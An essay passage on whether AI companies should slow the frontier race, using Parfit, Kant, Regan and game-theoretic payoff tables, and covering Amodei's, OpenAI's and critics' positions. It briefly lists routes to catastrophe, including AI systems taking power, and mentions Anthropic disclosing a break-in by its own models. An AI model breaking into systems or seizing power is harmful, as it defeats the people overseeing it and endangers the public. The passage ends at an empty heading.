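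In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit held that both acted wrongly because together they killed him, even though neither made a difference given what the other did. By the same reasoning, when three companies sell models that would help a hacker equally, none of them can excuse itself just by pointing to the other two.

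But Parfit's argument doesn't show that one company would prevent any harm by withdrawing. It also doesn't address Anthropic's claim that its replacement would do worse. George's friends make the same claim about his replacement, and someone who cares about the victims has to give it some weight.

### What if every developer reasoned this way?

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1785 that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The principle "race whenever it gives you an advantage" fails this test if every developer would prefer that all of them slowed down.

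A more careful company would instead propose the principle "Slow down if your rivals do, and race if they don't." If every company followed it, they could all slow down or all race, as in the assurance game, because it doesn't require anyone to slow down first. "Slow down whatever your rivals do" would guarantee the better outcome if everyone followed it, but a company that followed it alone could lose its position without any benefit.

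A company could also adopt a principle between these two. For example, it could slow down for three months and extend the slowdown only if its main rivals had joined by then. If all the companies adopted this principle, they would all slow down, and a company whose rivals ignored it would lose three months. Kant's test therefore gives a company a reason to take some risk in going first, without requiring it to hold back forever.

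The test is less useful against the principle "keep competing if you are the most careful company". If every company applied that principle honestly, only one would stay in the race, but the test can't determine which one when several claim to be the most careful.

### Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

Donald Regan tried to combine concern for results with the idea of doing one's part. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), he imagined two people who each have a button. If both push, the world gains 10 units of good. If neither pushes, it gains 6, and if only one pushes, it gains nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he can, given what the other does, but together they have missed the better result. A rule that both should push can also lead to a bad result, because someone who follows it when the other doesn't reduces the gain from 6 units to zero.

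The same problem can arise among developers. Suppose company C will race whatever happens, while A and B both want to make the world as safe as possible. The table gives the overall chance of a catastrophe.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 22% | 32% |
| **A races** | 32% | 30% |

If both of them slow, they can do enough safety work together to reduce the risk, even with C still racing. If only one slows, the risk rises slightly because the cautious company loses influence. Two well-meaning companies that each take the other's racing as given can therefore both keep racing, which leaves the risk at 30%.

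Regan's solution was that each agent should cooperate with whoever else is willing, and that those who cooperate should do whatever works best given how everyone else behaves. An agent first prepares to cooperate and finds out who else is willing. It then predicts what the unwilling will do, works out the best joint plan for the willing, and does its part. Here, A and B would find each other and slow down, which reduces the risk to 22%.

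If B is unwilling, the group consists only of A. A's best option is then to race, since racing gives a risk of 30% and slowing gives 32%. Under Regan's theory, A therefore doesn't have to make a futile sacrifice. If slowing alone would reduce the risk to 28%, A would have to slow alone.

When a company has no willing partners, Regan gives the same answer as the actual-conduct standard. When it may have partners, Regan asks more of it, because it has to look for them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting embedded evaluators as well, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the general direction. On Regan's view, each company should then have tried to find out whether the others would also slow down. A company that says it would slow down if others did, but doesn't try to find out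 whether they would, is not doing its part.

The weak point is identifying who is willing to cooperate. A company can gain by pretending to be willing while it keeps racing, and Regan's theory doesn't provide a way to check.

### A rule made in advance

A company might also hold to a fixed rule because it doesn't trust its own judgement under pressure. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, a company that decides case by case will find too many reasons to continue.

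Suppose a company faces 100 decisions about whether to go ahead before its safeguards are finished, and going ahead would be best in 20 of them. Judging each case under commercial pressure, it goes ahead in 60, including the right 20, and so makes 40 mistakes. If it always refused, it would make only 20. The fixed rule therefore does better unless a wrongful refusal does more than twice as much harm as wrongly going ahead. Someone who fears that one long pause would permanently hand the lead to a careless company may well think wrongful refusals are that harmful.

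G. E. Moore made a general version of this argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that breaking a useful rule may sometimes be right, but that people can't tell when, so they should never break it. He applied this only to rules that most people already follow. For other rules, he wanted people to judge the likely results directly. His argument is therefore much stronger for an established industry rule than for a pause by one company alone.

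Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading. An exchange sets the limit while everyone is calm, so that nobody has to choose it in a panic. They don't ask any company to slow down, but they want every developer to state publicly who can stop a training run and whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued.

A fixed rule can also shift the bias to the decision about whether the rule applies, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints about Anthropic's old promise to pause. And a company can rewrite its own rule, as Anthropic did. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also ask who outside the company can check its decision, and point out that football players don't call their own fouls. They find that at most AI companies today, outsiders can warn or publish but can't stop anything.

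### Against racing to AGI

The moral arguments mostly assume that a company gives something up by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute how much there is to lose. They argue that it would usually be against a powerful country's own interests to race its rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work.

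Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AGI would let one country dominate all the others. Supporters of racing expect the first country with AGI to gain a large enough lead, but it might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centres where developers train it. If AI progress became very fast, the leader might also lose control of its own system, and then no country would win the race.

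They also think that racing adds more danger than its supporters admit. They list five routes to catastrophe:

- AI systems with harmful goals take power.
- Someone uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid disruption causes society to break down.
- People gradually hand over control to AI systems.

Making AI do what its developers intend would deal with only the first. The others depend partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If it doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

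As an alternative, they propose international agreements with inspections and penalties, and cite cooperation between rivals during the Cold War. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's projects, because that could lead to war.

They present the argument by changing one country's payoffs in a two-country game step by step. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Outcome | The case for racing | After counting added danger | After reducing the prize | After adding cooperation |
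|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game only in the last step, which adds the gains from cooperation. Before that, in the third column of numbers, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country has no reason to risk holding back. Taken literally, the final numbers make holding back the better choice once the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in three. If cooperation raised the first payoff to 4 instead of 5, the threshold would be one in two.

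The arguments about danger apply fairly well to companies, and they weaken the case for a careful company staying in the race. Its care can make its own models safer but does little to prevent a war between states or a breakdown of society. Its safety advantage over a careless rival is therefore smaller than a comparison of their training methods would suggest.

The argument about the prize applies less well to companies. A company can profit greatly from even a short lead, without dominating the world. It also has less reason than a government to count the harm to a whole population. Cooperation also works differently for companies, because governments can impose a common rule on them, whereas no world government can impose one on states.

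Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that unrealistic, partly because they judged in 2025 that no AGI race between countries was under way. Companies in late 2026 are much closer to that case, because they are already racing and their leaders have said publicly that none of them can slow down alone.

### If the careful company leaves

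The most serious objection to refusing is that it may remove a cautious voice without reducing the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but he has stayed. He said Anthropic was trying its best, though it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If everyone who shared his fears left, people who worried less would replace them.

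One reply is that refusing to take part leaves fewer resources for the race. When a researcher resigns, the employer hires someone else, so the race loses only the time it takes to fill the post and any difference in what the two would contribute. A whole company is harder to replace, although its customers, chips and staff could move to its rivals. A company that stays in the race can also lose cautious staff. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August and later warned that people might not survive the race, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

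Refusal can also give the public evidence that a warning is sincere. People may reasonably doubt a company that warns of extinction while selling the technology. Coxon's warning was easier to believe because he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and the heads of rival companies agreed within days that development should slow. It is unclear how much he influenced them, because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry and Anthropic disclosed another break-in by its models the same week. Some critics dismissed his resignation as part of a campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. If a company stopped, people would suspect that it had simply fallen behind.

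The third reply doesn't depend on results. Glover discussed a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie comes to rule the world. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" adds the complaint that the people who would die never consented to the bet. A company can answer that those people would prefer a careful gambler to a careless one. If its departure would raise the risk from 20% to 30%, they would bear the added risk so that the company could keep a clean conscience.

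That answer resembles the defence of a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient without permission. The defence works because the doctor can't ask and the patient would probably agree. But the public can agree or refuse, and governments can act on its behalf. A developer that relies on this defence therefore ought to help people refuse, by telling them plainly how large it thinks the risk is and supporting laws that could stop its own work.

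## The case for slowing down to change what rivals do

So far, the careful company has mostly taken its rivals' conduct as given, whether it carried on because they will race or held back even though they will. But AI companies watch each other closely, hire from each other and copy what works, so one developer's choices may change what the others do. In the earlier example, the careful firm's slowdown made the world safer only if it also brought the careless firm's risk down from 30% to below about 26%. Some people think a developer can bring about a change like that by setting an example or by promising to slow down if its rivals do too.

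### The race to the top

Amodei calls the first method a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice can work, then relies on something like market pressure to spread it. In his November essay, he stressed that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for a responsible practice. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and he expects its published analyses of risk to improve public oversight of the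 industry.

This account comes from a chief executive defending his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The fact that 11 companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did is consistent with his account, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

This kind of pressure should spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a company would lose 20 researchers a year if it refused to admit outside evaluators, and it values each researcher at $5 million. It gains by admitting evaluators if doing so costs less than $100 million a year. But if matching a rival's two-month delay would cost it $1 billion in sales, it won't do so to keep the same 20 researchers. Publishing a technique has a similar limit, because rivals no longer have to pay to invent it but still have to pay to run it.

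Slowing down is one of the hardest practices to spread by example, because customers can't buy a delayed model and may buy a rival's instead. Amodei nevertheless began trying to do this in November, when he presented Anthropic's postponed training run and its 14-day waiting period as first steps towards rules he wants for every developer.

### Two races at once

Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' behavior, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports his strategy overall.

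In his December reply, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race towards better safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad tradeoff, partly because a company in second place can still set an example.

Suppose the overall risk would be 20% without Anthropic's influence. If Anthropic leads, its example cuts the risk by a quarter, to 15%, but the faster pace it sets raises the risk by a third, back to 20%. In second place, its example might cut the risk by only a fifth, to 16%, and its pace might raise it by only a tenth, to 17.6%. Nobody knows the real figures. Leading is the better choice only if dropping back would add more risk through lost influence than it would remove by slowing the pace. We can't tell from Anthropic's record whether it would, because the company has never deliberately dropped back.

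Mowshowitz also thinks the standard Anthropic sets in the race to the top is "woefully inadequate". If the most careful company's practices still leave a 15% risk, the risk stays at 15% even if every rival copies them perfectly. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei merely asserts that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, the race to the top needs a higher standard, and Anthropic could set one only by adopting more burdensome practices.

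He has a smaller worry that some recruits may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to the people they hope to hire. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

### Promising to slow if others do

A conditional commitment is less risky for the company that makes it, because the company has to slow down only if its rivals do. Anthropic came close to making one in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in its *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions held. Developers would need systems to check whether others around the world had really slowed, and the other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow verifiably too.

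Favaro and Clark predicted how Anthropic would act, which is weaker than a promise. They did not say how close to the frontier a developer must be to count, and they noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. They accepted that one company could pause alone immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less, because it would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation they wanted.

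Critics doubted Anthropic would ever have to act on the statement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't consider it a genuine call to slow down. The magazine asked Anthropic how such a slowdown would work and got no answer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called the statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse to slow down.

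A company's promise to slow down if every rival does the same may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. A company could reduce this danger by making its promise depend only on the two or three rivals whose conduct matters most to it.

Two companies that are each waiting for the other to slow first can break the deadlock if each agrees to act on the other's promise to slow. For example, each could sign a statement that it will slow on 1 March if the other has signed the same statement by then. If both sign, both have to slow that day. A company that signs alone gives up nothing, because it doesn't have to slow.

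### How confident a company has to be

The assurance game shows how much a company needs to know before it slows without such a guarantee. In the version described earlier, a company gets 3 if both companies slow, 2.5 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows alone.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. The expected payoff from slowing is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and the expected payoff from racing is 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above two in three, the threshold mentioned earlier. Compared with racing, slowing gains the company half a point if the rival slows too and loses it a whole point if the rival races, so the rival has to be more than twice as likely to slow as to race.

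The last column of the table gives the payoff from racing in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company that races alone gets 4 instead of 2.5.

| Chance that the rival slows | Slowing, in either game | Racing, assurance game | Racing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 67% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 2.60 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| 95% | 2.90 | 2.48 | 3.90 |

Two companies can both be willing to slow down and still race. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will slow down, each does better on average by racing, and both end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3.

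More rivals make this harder if one that keeps racing is enough to spoil a slowdown. If each of three rivals independently has an 80% chance of slowing, the chance that all three slow is only 51%. To raise that chance to two thirds, each rival would need about an 87% chance of slowing.

### Why words are weak evidence

A company could try to raise its rival's confidence just by announcing that it will slow. Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) explains why this may fail. In this assurance game, a company that has secretly decided to race gets 2.5 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races. Because it gains when the rival slows, it has as much reason to announce a slowdown as an honest company does.

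In a hypothetical group of 100 rivals, 50 will slow and 50 will race. All 50 that will slow make a pledge, but so do 40 that will race, for the publicity. Of the 90 that pledge, 50 will keep their word, so a pledge raises the chance that a rival will slow from 50% to only 56%. If 45 of the 50 that will slow also admit inspectors, but only 15 of those that will race do so because the rest fear exposure, then the chance that a company with inspectors will slow is 45 in 60, or 75%, which is above the threshold. To reach the threshold from even odds, evidence has to be at least twice as likely to come from a company that will slow as from one that will race.

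The employees' petition that Axios reported in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is weak evidence by this test. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

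They also disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the petition in company statements, while Meta declined to comment. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios, so it was not purely a staff protest.

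The petition may have mattered more for what it made public. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it helped establish "common knowledge". People have common knowledge of something when they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. Company A might be willing to slow and might believe B is willing too, but still race because it thinks B doesn't trust A. When Amodei signs the same public text as OpenAI's chief scientist and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta, each signer can see that the others have seen it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the petition the most important open letter in years, partly because he hadn't been sure such a letter could get this much support.

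### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan whose first step is for each company to give embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, he wants them to be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

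The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of competition law. Amodei wants companies to start work on voluntary standards while legislation is pending, and expects evaluators to make those standards easier to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

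In the third step, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while the US keeps its controls on chip exports to China. 24 Chasa lists four levels of ambition for these agreements: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, shared testing before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. Amodei thinks the last is unlikely any time soon. He also says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

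In the assurance game, the evaluators that Anthropic has already agreed to admit give rivals a reason to believe the company if it later says it has slowed. Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals this way, so it can become more confident in them only if they admit evaluators too, as OpenAI has promised to do. But companies can admit evaluators without slowing down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

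Rivals can also inspect each other. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Such tests could show whether a rival's products are safe but would reveal little about the speed of its next training run.

### Altman and Brockman's shared standards

OpenAI's position shifted during the year. In June, it argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. By mid-September, Altman was saying that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting, and that slowing down would be worth it, according to The Free Press Journal's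 *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. They argued that the standards must be shared so that a more cautious company doesn't lose ground to its rivals.

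They wrote that OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in the assurance game faces the same problem. Their example was OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. They said the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position but didn't say by how much.

As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. In principle, rivals could see a long slowdown at OpenAI as a flatter curve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques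 such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But without a test for when control is at risk, each company would judge for itself whether it was keeping that commitment.

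OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with the backing of a new international organisation. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders were still asking their rivals to begin work on such a limit.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a much more drastic commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

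A promise like this could give a rival a reason to become more careful, because OpenAI might then help it. It could also let the rival slow down near the end, because OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it.

OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the clause by late June 2026, when the Charter was still on its website, but the company no longer presents it as a guide to its conduct. In April, Altman (2026) set out a new list in *Our principles* that neither repeats the clause nor cancels it. Altman comes closest to it when he says he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. In *Our principles*, Altman promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, but he didn't explain what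 had become of the clause.

OpenAI could easily avoid acting on the clause even if it is still in force. OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious, and when the leading companies are only weeks apart, it can claim to be as close to AGI as anyone. The clause also conflicts with what OpenAI's leaders now say they want. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they favour a market in which many companies succeed over a race with one winner, whereas the clause would have OpenAI help a single project finish first.

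### When confidence is not enough

One company can also raise confidence by slowing first, where its rival can see it. If the payoffs are those of an assurance game, the rival's best reply is then to slow down, so it slows too. This can work without the first company convincing its rival of anything about the future, as long as the first company is right about the rival's payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows is left with a payoff of 1 because its rival races anyway. Pledges don't help either. If the rival slows with probability *p*, the table of payoffs makes racing worth 2 + 2*p* and slowing worth 1 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however likely the rival is to slow. Even a company certain of its rival's restraint would do better to race and take the lead.

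The payoffs have to change, and inspection can change them if the companies react to what it reveals. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts a year, inspectors catch a company racing alone after three months, and its rival then starts racing too. The cheat gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5. Its rival gets 1 and then 2, an average of 1.75. Slowing together is still worth 3, so this is now an assurance game, and a company does better by slowing if the chance that its rival will slow is above one in three. If the inspectors took six months to catch the cheat, it would average 3, the same as from slowing together, so it would gain nothing by being honest.

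A law with penalties could have the same effect, and the two companies' proposals differ most here. Altman and Brockman propose standards that developers would agree on among themselves. These might be enough if the companies are in an assurance game and mainly need to know what to expect of each other. In November, Amodei asked for legislation, which could also work in a prisoner's dilemma if the penalty for racing alone exceeded one point.

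The example with inspectors assumes that the cheat's advantage disappears once its rival starts racing again. Favaro and Clark warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If three months of secret work gave the cheat AI systems that could speed up its research, its rival might never catch up, and the cheat would keep collecting 4 after it was caught. Inspectors would then have to catch it before it had gained much, or the companies would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

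## The case against slowing down

Inspections and penalties are worth arranging only if a slowdown would do more good than harm. Many politicians, investors and executives think it wouldn't. Several of their objections are to new rules or to a national slowdown, not to one company taking more time.

### What delay costs

If AI is going to save lives, delaying it means more people will die. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, wants Americans to think about ending traffic deaths, curing cancer and ending poverty, according to a summary of his May podcast, *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026). Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and cancer kills about 10 million. If an AI advance would end both, about 11 million more people would die if it came a year late. Delay also costs money. World output is more than $100 trillion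 a year, so delaying a 1% gain by a year would lose over $1 trillion. The deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients an earlier cure would have saved.

But a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh those 11 million deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so a 0.14% chance of extinction equals about 11 million expected deaths. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces that chance by more than 0.14 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.8%. Even if AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

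Nick Bostrom reached a more extreme conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), because he also counted the people who could live if humanity spread through space. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He accepted that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people alive today, but the thresholds of 0.14 and 0.75 points are already based on those people alone.

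All of this assumes that researchers use the time well. If they learn nothing useful during a year of delay, the 11 million lives are lost for no benefit.

These figures probably overstate the harm of a delay. A new medicine still has to pass trials, and hospitals take years to adopt new tools, so a model that arrives six months late might delay a treatment by less than six months. People can also keep using existing models while a company holds back the next one. And if a rival releases an equally good model a month later, the public waits only a month. Opponents of unilateral restraint therefore can't claim both that rivals will immediately replace whatever a company withholds and that withholding it will cause many deaths.

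### The race with China

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event, he said there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and suggested that the large US defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay. He said, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China.

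The argument holds even if China's developers keep their systems perfectly under control, because an authoritarian government might still use those systems to break into other countries' networks or design better weapons. According to Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. He also says American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones are free to advance.

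But Bessent's "we" refers to the country, not to any one company. Suppose three American companies are nine, eight and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the first loses six months, the country's lead falls only from nine months to eight, because the second company is now in front. If all three lose six months, the country's lead falls to three. The China argument is therefore weak against one company slowing down but much stronger against a rule that binds only American companies, which is what Amodei wants Congress to pass. Someone who opposes unilateral restraint because only a common rule would be safe has to explain why a national rule wouldn't give China the lead.

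In November, Amodei estimated that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the news aggregator Freedom Bunker (2026). If Anthropic's six-week delay had set the whole country back six weeks, it would have used up 12% to 23% of such a lead. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors would cause more delay, because it would apply to every new frontier model. If research ran at half speed during each wait, two waits of 90 days would set progress back by 90 days, or half of a six-month lead.

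The United States could use some of its lead for safety work and remain ahead. But the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment work is longer than the lead. American companies could take that long and stay ahead only if China slowed too or the lead grew.

Amodei hopes to widen the American lead over China. According to The Indian Express, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. If the restrictions held Chinese developers to 80% of the American pace, the lead would grow by 2.4 months a year, and American companies could give up that much progress each year without China getting any closer.

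The restrictions probably don't work this well. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computers abroad, and American officials already worry about Chinese open models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper. The restrictions may also make an agreement harder to reach. China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

The Straits Times reports that American security agencies have accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models. Developers can use such output to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. If the accusation is true, copying helps China keep up, but an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, whether or not China agreed to it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

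### Who profits from caution

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. For instance, a $50 million audit would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized November revenue, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales.

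Horowitz is particularly concerned about open models, which he considers critical for security, innovation and competition. In the July podcast *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed the growing push to restrict them and what would happen if a handful of frontier companies came to dominate AI. Horowitz also has a financial interest, since his firm backs start-ups that would have to compete with those companies.

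Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights activist, distrusts the same companies from the left. At a Harvard event in the autumn, he argued that technology companies need investors to believe they are about to conquer another industry, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026). By that reasoning, a warning that AI could soon overpower humanity might also work as an advertisement. But Doctorow isn't arguing for a race, and none of his worries is a reason to build AI faster. He worries about monopoly, employers who make people serve machines, and a crash, because seven companies betting heavily on AI make up 35% of the value of the S&P 500 share index.

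Doctorow also thinks AI is "nowhere near recursive self-improvement", which would remove one of Amodei's main reasons for pacing. The evidence from November makes this hard to accept, even though Anthropic's models still can't build their successors without people. METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

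David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier, so they need neither an exemption from competition law nor evaluators to police their rivals. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he would conclude that they had wanted to capture the regulator all along. He wrongly ignored Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in one ranking in late October, but he was right that a company can slow down without permission. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up and shuts nobody out of the market, so the complaint about regulatory capture is an argument against rules, not against unilateral restraint.

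The objection that rules protect the leading companies from competition is more about how to design the rules than whether to have them. A law could exempt companies far from the frontier, although a start-up would then face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises a fair concern about who would evaluate the companies. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A government could deal with both problems by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies a fee. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it stands to gain.

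In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam makes a better argument against restricting AI to a few companies. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks that several competing companies are much safer than one, that open models further reduce the danger of monopoly, and that people who defend computer systems need wide access to good AI. He also wants different developers' models to check each other. Competition and open publication may speed up the race, but Naam's argument is about who holds power at the end of it.

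### What customers punish

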